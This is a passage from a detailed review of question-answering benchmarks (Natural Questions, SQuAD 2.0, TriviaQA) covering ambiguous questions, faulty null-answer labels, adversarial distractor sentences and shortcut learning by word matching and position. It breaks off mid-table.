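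In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the flagged questions without documents. Each model then rewrote the questions, and the other model answered the new versions. The results for Natural Questions are below. For the judged score, a language model compares the meaning of each answer with the gold answer.

| Answering model | Metric | Original question | Rewritten question | Gain |
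|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | token F1 | 37.0 | 57.3 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o | judged score | 58.0 | 73.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | token F1 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | judged score | 54.9 | 68.1 | 13.2 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that unclear questions, rather than limits of the models, cause many of the apparent failures. They also describe the experiment as an upper bound, because the model that rewrote each question could see the gold answer. It was instructed to write a question that the gold answer would settle "without dispute". In real use, the person asking doesn't yet know the answer, and a system that rewrites the question has to guess which reading the person meant.

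Because the rewriter saw the answer, its rewrites could also hide faults in the dataset. The question in the paper's title has the gold answer "Manchester City", but Manchester City plays in the Premier League, and the Championship is the division below it in English football. GPT-4o's original answer, Leicester City, fits the question better. The rewritten version asks which Premier League club had the highest revenue, and GPT-4o then gives the gold answer. The new question is clearer, but the apparent improvement comes from changing the question to fit a bad gold answer.

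The gold answer to "Who owns the majority of the US debt?" is "Japan and China", though together they hold far less than half. The rewritten question asks for the two foreign countries that hold the most, which changes the meaning and reveals how many countries to name.

Some rewrites may give away part of the answer more directly. Huang and colleagues measured the word overlap between questions and their gold answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For Natural Questions, the overlap rose from 0.049 to 0.077 with one rewriter and to 0.107 with the other. These values are still low, so copied words can explain only some of the gain, but a rewriter can also hint at the answer without using its words.

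Huang and colleagues rewrote only the flagged questions. Rewriting clear questions in the same way would have been a useful comparison. If a rewriter who knows the answer also raised scores on those by ten points, much of the gain on unclear questions would have nothing to do with clarity. The TriviaQA results are a partial check, because its questions were mostly clear to begin with. GPT-4o gained 7.8 points of token F1 on TriviaQA and Gemini lost 1.6, so rewriting by someone who knows the answer does not guarantee a large gain. But both models already scored about 76 and had less room to improve.

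The effect on a whole benchmark is smaller than the gains in the table because many, perhaps most, of the questions were not flagged. If the flagged share of Natural Questions is between 15.9% and 53.4%, the 20.3-point gain for GPT-4o would raise its overall token F1 by 3 to 11 points, and Gemini's would rise by 2 to 6. These figures are upper bounds, for the reasons above. They also assume a model that answers from memory. A system that receives the original page has less need to guess which film or season a question is about.

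### Answering ambiguous questions instead of removing them

Huang and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers should identify underspecified questions and possibly rewrite them. Min and colleagues disagree, and want systems to give every plausible answer and explain which reading of the question each belongs to. People often ask vague questions because they don't yet know much about a subject. They may not know, for example, that a film has two release dates. A benchmark without such questions would be tidier, but it would be a poorer measure of how well a system serves its users.

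Zhang, Niu and colleagues agree, and their experiments suggest that systems can learn to do this. They trained two seven-billion-parameter agents on the same questions, one with the original gold answers and the other with the expanded lists. On AmbigNQ, which neither had trained on, the first scored a whole-answer F1 of 44.6 and the second 48.1. The second also did slightly better on Natural Questions, with 51.4 against 49.3. Training on single answers evidently lowers scores, since it penalises an agent for finding a valid alternative.

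But an agent that always lists several answers would be tiresome to use, so it also has to detect when a question is ambiguous, which is still difficult. Lee, Park and colleagues built a detector that generates up to ten possible answers and uses a second model to check whether any of them contradict each other. On factual questions without supporting documents, it identified ambiguous questions with an F1 of 61.3, compared with 49.7 for calling every question ambiguous.

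A model's uncertainty is also a poor guide to whether a question is ambiguous. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" The answer could be "anagram" or "dyslexia". A model may be uncertain between them even if it has learned both, whereas uncertainty on a clear question usually means that it has not learned the answer. The researchers tested six measures of uncertainty on an eight-billion-parameter model. The measures scored about 0.54 at identifying AmbigNQ's ambiguous questions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used the model's internal activity scored 0.73.

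Ambiguity interferes with tests of whether a model's uncertainty predicts its errors. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that uncertainty predicted errors better on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones. If a benchmark mixes the two, a model can seem poor at detecting its own mistakes when its uncertainty is a reasonable response to a vague question.

Tang and colleagues propose that a model's response should depend on how many valid answers it has. It should answer if it has one, ask what the user means if it has several, and decline to answer if it has none. This is sensible for an assistant that can ask questions, but NQ-Open gives a system one attempt and no way to ask.

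Min and colleagues are right that a good system should handle ambiguous questions, but this does not justify a score that accepts only one of the valid answers. Their own metric partly rewards thoroughness as well as reading, since a system that gives one of two gold answers gets an F1 of only 0.67. A test of reading could instead keep the ambiguous questions and give full credit for any valid answer. It would need complete lists of answers, which even AmbigNQ lacks. Lee, Park and colleagues had to add missing answers to 56 of the 1,679 questions they kept.

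## Questions marked as having no answer

About half of the questions in Natural Questions have a null answer, and the label does not record why. One of them is "what harry potter movie came out in 2008", which has no answer because the studio postponed that year's film to 2009. Another is "who played will smith's girlfriend in independence day". The film's Wikipedia page names the actress, Vivica A. Fox, but the annotators missed her. A system loses points for answering either question.

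### Why questions have null answers

In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi studied why all five annotators had given a null answer to each of 450 questions from the development set. They searched the web for an answer to each question and sorted the questions into six categories. Native speakers did the same for 350 TyDi QA questions in Bengali, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu.

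| Cause | Natural Questions | TyDi QA, by language | Example from Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid question | 38% | 2–14% | the judds love can build a bridge album |
| Simple fact missing from the page | 25% | 50–74% | when is this is us season 2 released on dvd |
| No paragraph gives the full explanation | 20% | 0–11% | what is the difference between a bernese mountain dog and a swiss mountain dog |
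| Answer spread over several passages | 6% | 0–32% | how many states in india have at least one international border |
| Annotators missed the answer | 8% | 1–18% | who played will smith's girlfriend in independence day |
| False presupposition | 3% | 0–6% | what harry potter movie came out in 2008 |

Choosing a better Wikipedia page would have helped with only a few of the questions. When a simple fact was missing from the page, Asai and Choi found it on another Wikipedia page in 22% of cases and outside Wikipedia in about three-quarters. For TyDi QA, they found about half of such answers on other Wikipedia pages, so the search used to select its pages had picked the wrong one more often.

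Another 26% of the null answers come largely from the rule that a single paragraph, table or list must contain the whole answer. For example, a system that counted the Indian states with an international border by combining several passages would be marked wrong, even if the count was correct.

Invalid questions are the largest category and the hardest to define. Annotators rejected 14% of training questions as bad, which accounts for about 27% of the null answers, compared with 38% in Asai and Choi's sample. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) reports a separate check of 100 unanswerable questions from the development set, in which 20 were not questions at all, such as "all I want for christmas is you mariah carey tour", and four were vague. Asai and Choi agreed on only about 70% of their first 100 questions, but on over 90% of new ones after discussing the categories.

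### False presuppositions

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "Who is the current monarch of France?" presupposes that France has a monarch. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* that failed presuppositions explain about 21% of the null answers in Natural Questions, seven times Asai and Choi's figure.

Researchers took 100 random questions that began with words such as "who" or "what" and had five null answers. Two of them read the Wikipedia pages, and for 30 questions both concluded that the question presupposed something the page did not support. One was "what is the stock symbol for mars candy". Mars has none because its shares are not publicly traded. Since questions of this form make up about 69% of the development set, they multiplied 30% by 0.69 to get 21%.

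Most of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from their different definitions. Kim and colleagues count a presupposition as failed if the given page does not confirm it, even if it is true. The question about the *This Is Us* DVD presupposes that the DVD has a release date. Asai and Choi found the date elsewhere and classified the question as asking for a simple fact missing from the page, but by Kim and colleagues' definition its presupposition fails. The 3% is therefore a better estimate of how many questions rest on a false belief, because the 21% also includes many whose page lacks the relevant information.

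Kim and colleagues asked five people to compare responses to 100 questions with failed presuppositions. The five preferred an explanation, such as "we could not verify that you can buy a Japanese Dwarf Flying Squirrel anywhere", to being told only that the question was unanswerable. The official score gives no credit for the explanation.

Presuppositions were difficult to check automatically. The best method Kim and colleagues tried judged whether the page supported a presupposition with 79% accuracy, compared with 78% for always choosing the more common label. When Kim and colleagues added presuppositions and these judgements to the input of ETC, a model designed for long documents, its accuracy at deciding whether a question was answerable rose only from 69.5% to 70.3%.

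### What a missed answer costs

Kim and colleagues found that the page did answer 8% of their questions, the same share that Asai and Choi found. Marking an answerable question as having no answer can make a better reader score lower than a worse one.

Suppose a test has ten questions. Six require an answer and four require a null answer, but one of those four is the question about *Independence Day*, and the page does name Vivica A. Fox. Systems A and B both answer five of the six correctly and give null answers to the sixth and to the three questions that really have no answer. They differ only on the *Independence Day* question, where B finds Fox's name and A does not.

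| | Answers given | Counted as correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the faulty label | 5 | 5 | 100% | 5/6 | 90.9 |
| B, with the faulty label | 6 | 5 | 83.3% | 5/6 | 83.3 |
| A, with the label corrected | 5 | 5 | 100% | 5/7 | 83.3 |
| B, with the label corrected | 6 | 6 | 100% | 6/7 | 92.3 |

The effect on the full test is smaller. If the page answers 8% of the 3,222 development questions that require a null answer, a perfect reader would give about 258 answers that count as wrong and would score an F1 of 97.3. A weaker system loses less because it finds fewer of the missed answers.

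The true share of missed answers may be higher than 8%, because both studies left out the questions marked as having no answer even though one of the five annotators found one.

Null answers in the training data are even less reliable, because each comes from one person. They make up 51% of the training labels, compared with 41% of the development set under the official rule. If the two sets contain similar questions, at least a fifth of the null answers in the training set belong to questions that would count as answerable under that rule.

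### How much depends on deciding when to answer

To measure this, Asai and Choi gave systems part of the solution. In one experiment, they told ETC whether each development question required a short answer, only a long answer, or a null answer. In another, they gave it the correct paragraph.

| What ETC received | Long answer F1 | Short answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and page only | 75.8 | 57.4 |
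| Also the type of answer | 84.6 | 62.5 |
| Also the correct paragraph | | 62.4 |
| Both | | 68.3 |

Supplying only the type of answer raised the long-answer score by 8.8 points, to within three points of the super-annotator's. RikiNet gained ten points, and a system for TyDi QA gained 13. These systems were evidently good at choosing a passage when they did not also have to determine whether any passage answered the question.

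Asai and Choi point out that ETC easily beat a single annotator when it was given the labels for whether each page contained an answer. The comparison is unfair because the annotator had to decide that without help. Any mistakes in the labels were also passed to ETC, so part of its gain came from having what the annotators had recorded, whether or not it was correct.

### Unanswerable questions written to deceive

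To make SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2018) added 53,775 deliberately unanswerable questions to the original SQuAD. They showed crowdworkers a paragraph and asked them to write questions it could not answer. Each question had to refer to something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer.

One paragraph mentions "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales" and, just after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A crowdworker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't give the treaty's name, but a careless reader might answer with the name of the later act.

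Kwiatkowski and colleagues argue that systems can identify the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 "with little reasoning", whereas Natural Questions requires a system to judge whether a paragraph contains all the necessary evidence. Many SQuAD 2.0 questions support this argument. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the unanswerable ones and found that half depended on an added or removed negation, an antonym, or a changed name, number or date. A reader can often notice such changes by comparing the question with one sentence of the passage.

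In 2018, the best system scored a token F1 of 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a program that never answered. About half of the systems' wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers that the crowdworkers had identified.

Asai and Choi's 2021 comparison is a better test of the claim. They trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it was answerable, and compared it with systems that also read the text. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

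| | Natural Questions | TyDi QA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 58.9 | 58.2 | 50.0 |
| Question alone | 72.7 | 70.2 | 63.0 |
| Question and text | 82.5 | 79.4 | 94.1 |
| Agreement between two annotators | 78.9 | 86.9 | |

By 2021, systems could identify most of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues had said, but they needed the paragraph to do it. The text improved accuracy by 31 points on SQuAD 2.0 and by only ten on Natural Questions.

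Two annotators agreed on only 78.9% of the questions in Natural Questions, and inconsistent labels limit how well any system can do. The systems also had far more to read, since a Natural Questions page has more than a hundred paragraphs on average. The lower accuracy on Natural Questions therefore does not prove that its questions need more reasoning.

### Newer models and faulty labels

Current models rarely answer SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, and many of their remaining errors may be due to wrong labels. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested models on 10,000 questions, 5,010 of them labelled unanswerable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered 8.5% of these and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 11.3%, though both had instructions to abstain when the passage gave no answer.

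A language model then judged whether the passage supported each answer. It saw the passage, the question and the answer, but not the label, and accepted over 90% of the answers. The accepted answers amount to 7.7% of the questions marked unanswerable for Claude and 10.3% for Gemini. Rajpurkar and colleagues had found in 2018 that 7 of the 100 questions they inspected were answerable after all, so faulty labels could account for most of these apparent errors. But the judge may also have made some of the same mistakes as the models, accepting plausible answers that the passage didn't support, and Sekharan and colleagues don't treat its verdicts as proof that the labels are wrong.

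Researchers who reuse Natural Questions to test whether models abstain often replace its passages, which creates other problems. One modified version replaces an answerable question's long answer with a similar paragraph from the same article, then counts the question as unanswerable. Wikipedia articles often repeat facts, so the new paragraph may also contain the answer.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) used this version in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* and inspected some of their method's mistakes. Of 25 questions labelled unanswerable that the method had classified as answerable, 11 had the wrong label, compared with 3 of 25 from SQuAD 2.0. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) left the modified version out of *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets for testing abstention, because models could answer many of its questions without a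 passage. They kept SQuAD 2.0, and *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses SQuAD 2.0 as part of that collection.

A question marked as having no answer can also turn out to have one when a system searches more pages. *CLAPNQ* (Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues, 2024) includes such questions in a test where systems search several thousand Wikipedia pages. Annotators checked a sample of ten and found that the search had returned a relevant passage for five.

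### Whether predicting a null answer is a reading skill

Recognizing that a question has no answer is only partly a reading skill on Natural Questions. Asai and Choi's error rates show that a system's success depends on why the question has no answer. The table gives the share of questions marked as having no answer that each system wrongly classified as answerable.

| Cause | Questions | Question alone | Question and page |
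|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid question | 165 | 8.5% | 7.2% |
| Simple fact missing from the page | 112 | 33.9% | 24.1% |
| No paragraph gives the full explanation | 87 | 16.9% | 22.9% |
| Answer spread over several passages | 29 | 27.5% | 18.5% |
| False presupposition | 14 | 42.8% | 14.3% |
| Annotators missed the answer | 35 | 47.2% | 48.6% |

Systems could recognise invalid questions almost as well without the page as with it. For example, "which of the following would result in an snp?" is missing its list of options. A system can also learn that requests such as "top 10 air defense systems in the world" seldom have an answer in a single paragraph. These clues raise scores, and they are artefacts if the test is supposed to measure reading.

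Reading did help when the page lacked a simple fact or the question had a false presupposition, although the sample includes only 14 false presuppositions. In these cases a system has to detect that a page on the right subject does not answer the question. One user asked "who sang the song angel of my life", and the page was about Billy Joel's song "My Life". The system answered "Billy Joel" with high confidence, which is clearly a reading error.

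How readily a system should answer also depends on the dataset. Rosenthal and colleagues paired null questions with a random passage from the original page. On the development set, GPT-4 declined to answer only 18% of them, while a much smaller model trained on their data declined 89%. The smaller model is probably not the better reader, but it had learned from 3,745 examples, almost half of them unanswerable, how often declining is the correct response on this test.

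Lavi and colleagues found evidence of both a general ability and habits specific to each dataset. They looked for a pattern in a language model's internal activity that indicated when a passage did not answer a question. A pattern found on one dataset also worked fairly well on others, so it probably reflects something about the relation between question and passage. But the level of activity that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions differed between datasets, so the researchers had to adjust it for each one.

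SQuAD 2.0 is the better test of whether a system detects that a passage lacks the answer, even though its questions are artificial. Natural Questions would test this better if its null-answer scores excluded invalid questions and questions whose answers the annotators missed. Together, these make up 46% of the null-answer questions in Asai and Choi's sample.

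## Matching words and positions instead of reading

The system that answered "Billy Joel" to "who sang the song angel of my life" could have done so without understanding the page, which is about Joel's song "My Life". The page shares the words "my life" with the question and contains Joel's name, and a "who" question needs a person as its answer. This shortcut gives the wrong answer here, but it often gives the right one, and then the score does not show whether the system understood the text.

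### How the shortcut works

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, describe the shortcut as two rules. The answer should be of the expected type, such as a date for a "when" question, and many of the question's words should appear near it.

One of their examples is the question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage says that building activity occurred in many palaces and churches. A later sentence lists the Krasinski Palace (1677–1683), the Wilanow Palace (1677–1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688–1692). A careful reader connects the two sentences to understand that these are the years of construction. The shortcut makes that step unnecessary. "When" calls for a date, and the correct answer, 1688–1692, is the only one of the three date ranges that comes directly after the church's name.

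Another question asks for the date of the record low temperature in Fresno, California. The passage gives the date of the record high, July 8, 1905, and then that of the record low, January 6, 1913. Both are dates, so the answer type does not distinguish them. The question's important words all appear near the 1905 date, with "temperature" and "Fresno" before it and "record low" after it. Only "record low" is near the 1913 date. Matching nearby words therefore gives the wrong answer, 1905. A person avoids the mistake by noticing that the word "while" separates the two records.

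### Simple systems on SQuAD

Weissenborn and colleagues built a program that followed the two rules closely. It treated every run of up to ten words in the passage as a possible answer and scored each run on how well it fitted the expected answer type and how many of the question's words occurred within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side. It then chose the run with the highest total. The program reached a token F1 of 56.2 on SQuAD's development set, compared with 51.0 for the model that Rajpurkar and colleagues had published with the dataset. The best systems of the time were about 20 points ahead.

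Their second system, FastQA, was a neural network that read the passage in order. An early version scored 58.2 without any information about matching words, and 71.8 when the researchers marked each passage word that also occurred in the question. The finished system scored 77.1 on the test set, close to the 77.9 of the best competing single model.

Marking the shared words raised scores by 13.6 points, which seems to be strong evidence that systems did little more than match words, but Weissenborn and colleagues offer another explanation. Without the marks, the network had to process the passage before it knew the question, so it had to keep track of everything somebody might ask. A person who heard the question only after reading the passage would also do worse.

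The system's wrong answers are better evidence of the shortcut than its correct ones, because a careful reader would have given the correct ones too. The researchers inspected 55 wrong answers and attributed 35 of them to the shortcut, including the one about Fresno. They also found that the shortcut would have produced 44 of 50 correct answers.

The shortcut suits SQuAD because a single sentence usually contains everything needed to answer the question. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) checked 50 questions by hand in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*. They could answer 49 from the paragraph, and 45 of those (92%) from just one sentence.

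Finding that sentence was also easy. A standard formula that counts the words each sentence shares with the question, giving more weight to rare words, ranked the right sentence first for 81.2% of SQuAD questions. SQuAD's paragraphs have about five sentences, so a random choice would be right about 20% of the time. On NewsQA, a dataset of news articles with about 20 sentences each, the same formula ranked the right sentence first for 49.8% of questions.

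Min, Zhong and colleagues then gave a system only the sentence with the answer. Its F1 was 85.1, slightly higher than the 83.1 for the same type of system with the full paragraph. But a question that needs only one sentence can still require careful reading of it, as in the Fresno example, where both dates are in the same sentence.

### Adding a distracting sentence

If a system relies on the shortcut, a sentence that resembles the question without answering it should mislead the system. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested this by adding one sentence to the end of each SQuAD paragraph. They made the sentence in four steps:

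1. They changed the meaning of the question by replacing names and numbers with similar ones, and other words with their opposites. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. They took a false answer of the same type as the real one from a prepared list, in this case "Central Park".
3. They combined the two into a statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
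4. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and other workers rejected sentences that were still ungrammatical or that contradicted the correct answer.

On 1,000 questions, the average F1 of 16 published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The figure people usually cite is this worst case, because the researchers had up to five distracting sentences for each question and counted the one that lowered a system's score the most.

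A milder version used one of the sentences, picked at random. The systems' average fell roughly 29 points, to about 47, while people lost only 3.4 points, from 92.6 to 89.2. This version gives the fairer comparison because people also make occasional mistakes, and counting the worst of five attempts exaggerates those mistakes.

For the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the answers that changed from right to wrong came from the added sentence. For example, one paragraph says that the American football player John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. The researchers added, "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a system that had correctly answered "John Elway" now answered "Jeff Dean".

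The systems may have relied on matching words even when they answered correctly. When one of the four systems still answered correctly after a sentence was added, the question shared a four-word sequence with the original paragraph in 41.5% of cases, compared with 21.0% when the added sentence misled it.

Nonsense text could mislead the systems even when it was not built from the question's words. In another test, a computer searched for strings of ten common words that would confuse a system, and these strings cut the average F1 of the four systems from about 76 to 46.1. When the search could also use words from the question, the average fell to 6.7.

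Training on distracting sentences raised one system's F1 on the altered paragraphs from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the distracting sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and changed the list of false answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and reject the false answers it had seen before.

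These systems mainly had trouble finding the right sentence. When Min, Zhong and colleagues gave two later systems that sentence, both scored above 80 on the altered paragraphs, compared with 52.6 and 57.7 when they had to read the whole text. A program that selected a sentence for them raised the scores only to 59.7 and 58.5.

The experiment shows that a system could score about 75 on SQuAD while often failing to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only resembles the question. None of these drops in score measures how much the shortcut inflates ordinary SQuAD scores, because normal Wikipedia paragraphs seldom contain a sentence that repeats most of a question and gives a false answer.

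### Questions written to defeat a model

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) changed the questions instead of the passages. Each crowdworker wrote a question about a SQuAD passage, highlighted the answer and then saw a model's answer. The researchers kept the question only if the model's answer had little or no overlap with the worker's. They collected 12,000 questions this way with each of three increasingly strong models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa.

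The table compares these questions with SQuAD's. The second column gives the average length in words of the longest sequence a question shares with its passage. The last two columns give token F1 for a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD and for people.

| Questions written against | Longest shared sequence | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| no model (SQuAD) | 3.0 | 86.3 | |
| BiDAF | 2.2 | 64.3 | 78.5 |
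| BERT | 2.1 | 43.5 | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 2.0 | 26.7 | 73.7 |

People who tried to defeat a model wrote questions that shared fewer words with the passage. They also chose fewer dates, names and numbers as answers, which are the types a system can most easily pick out. The researchers labelled 100 questions from each set by hand. The passage stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those written to defeat BiDAF.

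The instructions may explain part of this. The workers wrote their questions on a page with a reminder to avoid words from the paragraph, so they knew about the weakness before they started. SQuAD's workers had a similar reminder but didn't have to write questions that would beat a model.

Overlap also explains only some of the difficulty. The longest shared sequence was just 0.2 words shorter in the questions written against RoBERTa than in those written against BiDAF, but RoBERTa's score was almost 38 points lower. Some of that drop comes from selection, because the RoBERTa set contains only questions that one copy of the model had got wrong. That copy scored 5.9 on them, while copies that Bartolo and colleagues trained on the same data from different random starting points averaged 26.7. The first copy therefore got some of the questions wrong only because of chance variation in its training.

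### Whether Natural Questions avoids the problem

The people who typed the queries in Natural Questions could not copy the passage's wording, but they often used the same words anyway. In Bartolo and colleagues' samples, the passage stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question for 42% of the questions from Natural Questions and 57% of those from SQuAD. Each sample had 100 questions, so the true difference could be from about 1 to 29 percentage points.

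The search results of Lee and colleagues also suggest that SQuAD and NQ-Open differ only in how well word matching works on them. A system that found its documents by matching words with BM25 beat one with their trained search on SQuAD. It lost on NQ-Open, but still got four-fifths of the other system's score.

Two of their examples show what each method does well. For "how many senators per state in the us", word matching led to a passage about Georgia's constitution, which allows up to 56 state senators. The trained search found a passage saying that each state has two senators in the US Senate. For "when was diary of a wimpy kid double down published", word matching found the right book and its publication date. The trained search found a passage about how the series began, and the system gave the date of an earlier book.

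These results are for searches of all of Wikipedia, so they do not show how much a system relies on shared words once it has the right page.

On that point, the system that Kwiatkowski and colleagues published with the dataset is suggestive. To choose a long answer, it combined a neural network's judgement of each passage with three simpler pieces of information:

- the number of words that the passage shares with the question
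- the same count with more weight for rare words
- the passage's position on the page, with a separate learned value for each of the first 19 passages and one for all the rest

The researchers evidently expected word matching and position to help. They report no scores without these cues, so it is unclear how many of the system's 54.8 points on long answers came from them.

### Damaged questions and passages

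Another way to test for shortcuts is to remove information that a reader needs and see whether the system still answers correctly. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained a small version of BERT on each of five datasets and then damaged the test questions or passages.

Their version of Natural Questions supplies the paragraph the annotator marked, so it is much easier than the official test. The table shows token F1 for three of the datasets.

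| Change to the test | Natural Questions | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 75.6 | 58.7 |
| Sentences of the passage in random order | 64.5 | 70.5 | 38.7 |
| Only the first half of the question | 61.4 | 36.4 | 45.8 |
| Only the first word of the question | 50.3 | 22.8 | 31.8 |
| No question | 32.7 | 49.5 | 30.4 |
| Filler word added to the question | 67.6 | 69.5 | 56.5 |
| Question negated | 68.9 | 2.0 | 42.0 |

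When given only the first word of each question, the system kept 68% of its normal score on Natural Questions. It had no other question words to match, so it must have chosen a likely phrase of the right type. Natural Questions may avoid some of SQuAD's word overlap, but it is more vulnerable than SQuAD to this kind of guessing.

Sen and Saffari wrote a simple rule to test how well a system could score using the answer type alone. The rule chose the first person named in the passage for "who" questions, the first date for "when", the first place for "where", and the first organisation, event or work of art for "what". It scored 35.9 on Natural Questions and 30.0 on SQuAD 2.0. Choosing the first person for every question scored 24.1 and 26.7.

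Google probably made the guess easier by favouring questions that begin with "who", "when" or "where", because these words reveal the type of the answer. The passages in this version are also short, averaging 96 words, and many may mention only one or two people or dates.

Some of the points come from correctly giving no answer rather than from guessing a phrase. A system that never answers scores about 50 on SQuAD 2.0, which explains why the system trained on it did better with no question than with one word. Sen and Saffari's version of Natural Questions also contains questions without a short answer, which make up about a quarter of the questions with a long answer in the full dataset. Part of the 50.3 could therefore come from correctly giving no answer. The simple rule almost always gives an answer, so its 35.9 is a cleaner measure of what can be guessed from the type.

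**Shuffled sentences.** Putting the sentences in random order lowered scores by nine points on Natural Questions and five on SQuAD 2.0. Sen and Saffari correctly conclude that systems can answer many questions without understanding how a paragraph fits together, but a person could too whenever one sentence contains the answer, because shuffling leaves each sentence intact. The result also shows that the systems did not depend much on where in the paragraph the answer appeared. Scores fell by 20 points on TriviaQA, whose passages average 746 words.

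**Added words.** Inserting "really", "definitely" or "actually" does not change a question's meaning, but it lowered the system's score on Natural Questions by six points. Negation should have had a much larger effect. Sen and Saffari turned questions such as "Who was the Norse leader?" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader?" and counted how often the system still gave the original answer, so a lower score is better. On Natural Questions, the score fell only from 73.5 to 68.9 because the system mostly ignored the negation.

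On SQuAD 2.0, the score dropped to 2.0, but this doesn't necessarily show that the system understood the negation. In the training set, 85% of questions containing "n't" are unanswerable, compared with 37% in Natural Questions, so the system could have learned to give no answer whenever it saw "n't". A classifier can similarly learn that "nobody" signals a contradiction in SNLI.

**Wrong training answers.** Sen and Saffari also replaced 90% of the answers in the training data with random words from the same passage. On answerable questions, the system trained on Natural Questions still scored 19.4, down from 70.6, and the one trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 32.1, down from 78.5. They take this as a sign that some test questions are trivially easy.

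This is weaker evidence than the missing words. The systems still had thousands of correct examples in the remaining tenth of the answers, and they would not learn a consistent wrong habit from random errors. Bartolo and colleagues trained a larger version of BERT on only 10,000 SQuAD questions, and it scored 82.7.

### The first paragraph

In the official Natural Questions test, a system has to find the long answer on a whole page, so a paragraph's position can also serve as a cue. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried a rule that always chose the first paragraph, whatever the question. Its F1 for long answers was 27.8 on the development set and 28.3 on the test set.

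These figures understate how often the first paragraph is right. The rule never gives a null answer, so it is wrong on every question that requires one, which is 41% of the total. Among the questions that require a long answer, it was correct for 37.8%. A typical page has more than a hundred paragraphs, so a random choice would almost always be wrong.

There are two likely reasons why the marked answers are often near the top of the page. A Wikipedia article usually begins with a summary of the most important facts, which are also the facts that people search for, so a sensible reader would look there first. Annotators were also told to mark the earliest sufficient passage, which favours the top of the page.

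Only the second reason is an artefact, and the scores do not show how much each contributes. To find out, someone would have to mark every passage that answers each question, then check how often the first paragraph was the only correct choice.

Systems can also learn which part of a particular page people tend to ask about, since most pages in the development set also occur in the training set. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested a rule that gave the page's most common annotation in the training data. It found only 20.0% of the required long answers, but 43.1% of the answers it gave were correct, about twice the rate of the first-paragraph rule. Its F1 was 27.3.

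These cues cannot explain most of a good system's score. The 2019 baseline had about twice the F1 of either rule, and later systems reached almost 80. A passage's position on the page also does not matter in NQ-Open or in versions that supply the passage.

### Using a cue and relying on it

Word matching can be a reasonable way to find an answer. A passage that answers a question usually mentions the same people and things as the question, and a person looking for a fact scans the page for those words.

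Lee and colleagues call word overlap a very useful feature for search and measured its value. They trained their search system to identify which passage a sentence came from. In 90% of the examples, they removed the sentence from the passage, so the system had to rely on meaning. In the other 10% they left it in, which let the system learn to match words too.

Always removing the sentence lowered the score on NQ-Open's development set by almost ten points. Never removing it lowered the score by six points and gave almost the same results as BM25, so the best system needed both skills.

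Sen and Saffari found that systems do better on questions that share many words with the passage. This doesn't prove that the systems are matching words, because a good reader might also find such questions easier. Sen and Saffari also found that fewer systems recognised an unanswerable question when it shared many words with the passage. This is stronger evidence, because matching words would lead a system to answer when it shouldn't.

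Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, used this difference in an experiment that kept the overlap high in every question and varied whether it was misleading. Crowdworkers rewrote SQuAD 2.0 questions to share more words with the passage without changing what the questions meant. This produced 365 questions, about half of them unanswerable, and the system had to decide which ones the passage answered.

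One passage says that almost all full-size American cars had shrunk by 1979, and that Chrysler stopped making its full-size luxury sedans at the end of the 1981 model year. It answers "By which year did full sized American cars shrink to be smaller?" but not "What vehicle category did Chrysler change to in 1977?", although the passage mentions vehicle categories, Chrysler and 1977.

A system that treats shared words as proof of an answer will do well on the answerable questions and badly on the others, while one that uses them only to find the relevant sentence should do about equally well on both. The gap between the two scores therefore measures how much a system relies on shared words as proof. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions for two sizes of ELECTRA, a language model similar to BERT.

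| | Smaller ELECTRA | Larger ELECTRA |
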